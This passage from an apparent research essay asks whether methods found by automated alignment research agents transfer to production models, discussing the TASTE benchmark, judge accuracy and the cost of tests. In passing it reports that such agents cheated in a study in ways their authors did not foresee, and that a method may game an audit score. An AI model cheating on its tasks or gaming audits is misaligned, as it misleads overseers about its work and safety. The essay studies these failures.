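If experts or AI models could recognise the methods that will work in production, a company could skip many of these tests. The closest measurement of such judgement is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), in which ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

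Scores from researchers outside that discussion favoured the same proposal about 77% of the time. The best of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other 18 scored within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Even the 60% may be mostly luck. With 92 pairs, a guessing model's score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average. There is some evidence that Fable 5 does better than guessing. Baig and colleagues found that its score rose from 48% to 60% as they let it reason for longer, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. But swapping the order of the two proposals changed the probabilities several models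 gave by up to 25 percentage points.

The human figure may also be lower than experts could achieve. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, which matches the paper's schedule of 150 minutes for 15 proposals. *TasteVal* (2026), a later benchmark of skill at designing experiments, gives its 24 experts 4 to 16 hours to read about the field before they start.

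TASTE measures skill at judging proposals, not at predicting whether results will transfer. Testing the latter would involve showing people a method and its small-scale results, asking them whether the gain will hold in a specific larger setting, and comparing their answers with what happened.

The April study gives some reason to doubt that people would do well. Wen and colleagues write that AARs succeeded in many directions the team had expected to fail, and that none of the five authors predicted how the AARs would cheat. Reading the records of a run may not help much either. At Arcadia Impact, each run produced a couple of hundred code changes full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often formed wrong impressions.

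Imperfect judgement could still help researchers decide which methods to test first. Suppose 20% of methods transfer. If a judge is right 77% of the time, both about methods that transfer and about those that don't, 46% of the methods the judge approves will transfer. With a judge who is right 60% of the time, the figure is 27%. Either judge would save some trials, but more than half of the approved methods would still fail to transfer.

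### Are the tests worth the cost?

A company may have only one or two chances a year to test anything in a full production run. Most of the seven tests don't need a full run, and they are partly meant to screen out weak methods before one. Most alignment methods change only the stages after pretraining, so both versions in a trial can start from the same pretrained model.

A company can also test several methods in the same runs. With four methods and eight runs, it can include each method in half the runs, in different combinations, and compare those four runs with the other four. Testing the methods separately with equally large groups would take 20 runs, even if they shared one control group. The combined design works well only if the methods don't interfere much with each other. If the company can do only two runs, it can test all four methods as a package, as Karpathy did with his agent's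 20 changes, but it won't learn which ones helped.

Shorter searches could free some of the compute needed for tests. In the August study, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the average run. In the week-long search on a 72-billion-parameter model, the best submission came 80 hours before the end and was followed by 112 others. Those 80 hours used about 7,700 processor-hours, enough for some 15,000 half-hour runs on small models. Nobody could have known at the time that the search had peaked, but a rule to stop after, say, 50 submissions without improvement would have saved much of this compute.

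Human findings rarely meet this standard, so applying it to AARs may seem unfair. Companies presumably adopt many human ideas after a few small experiments and some discussion. But the poor record of published transformer modifications suggests that human ideas would benefit from the same tests, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* acknowledges that human alignment research also contains undetected errors.

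There are still reasons to be stricter with AARs. A team of agents that tries 150 ideas has far more chances to get a lucky result than a person who tries five. Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes, so agreement between five of them is weaker evidence than agreement between five independent laboratories. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), the paper behind the post, argues that automated research could persuade people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe even if no agent tries to deceive them. If a company relies on a finding as evidence of safety, a false positive could do much more harm than a wasted training run.

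The most serious objection to all of these tests is that searching directly on the target model may take fewer resources. In the Opus 4.8 trial, each attempt took about an hour. At that rate, a company has little reason to search on a small model and then test whether the result transfers. It also doesn't need to measure the method's condition separately or fit a trend across model sizes.

The other tests still apply to the best of 50 datasets, because it may have scored highest partly by luck, may improve the audit score more than the behaviour itself, and may lose its effect in later training. Direct search is also much less attractive for changes early in production training, because every attempt would have to include the later stages. And a company can't use direct search to have a method ready for its next model, because the search requires that model to exist already.
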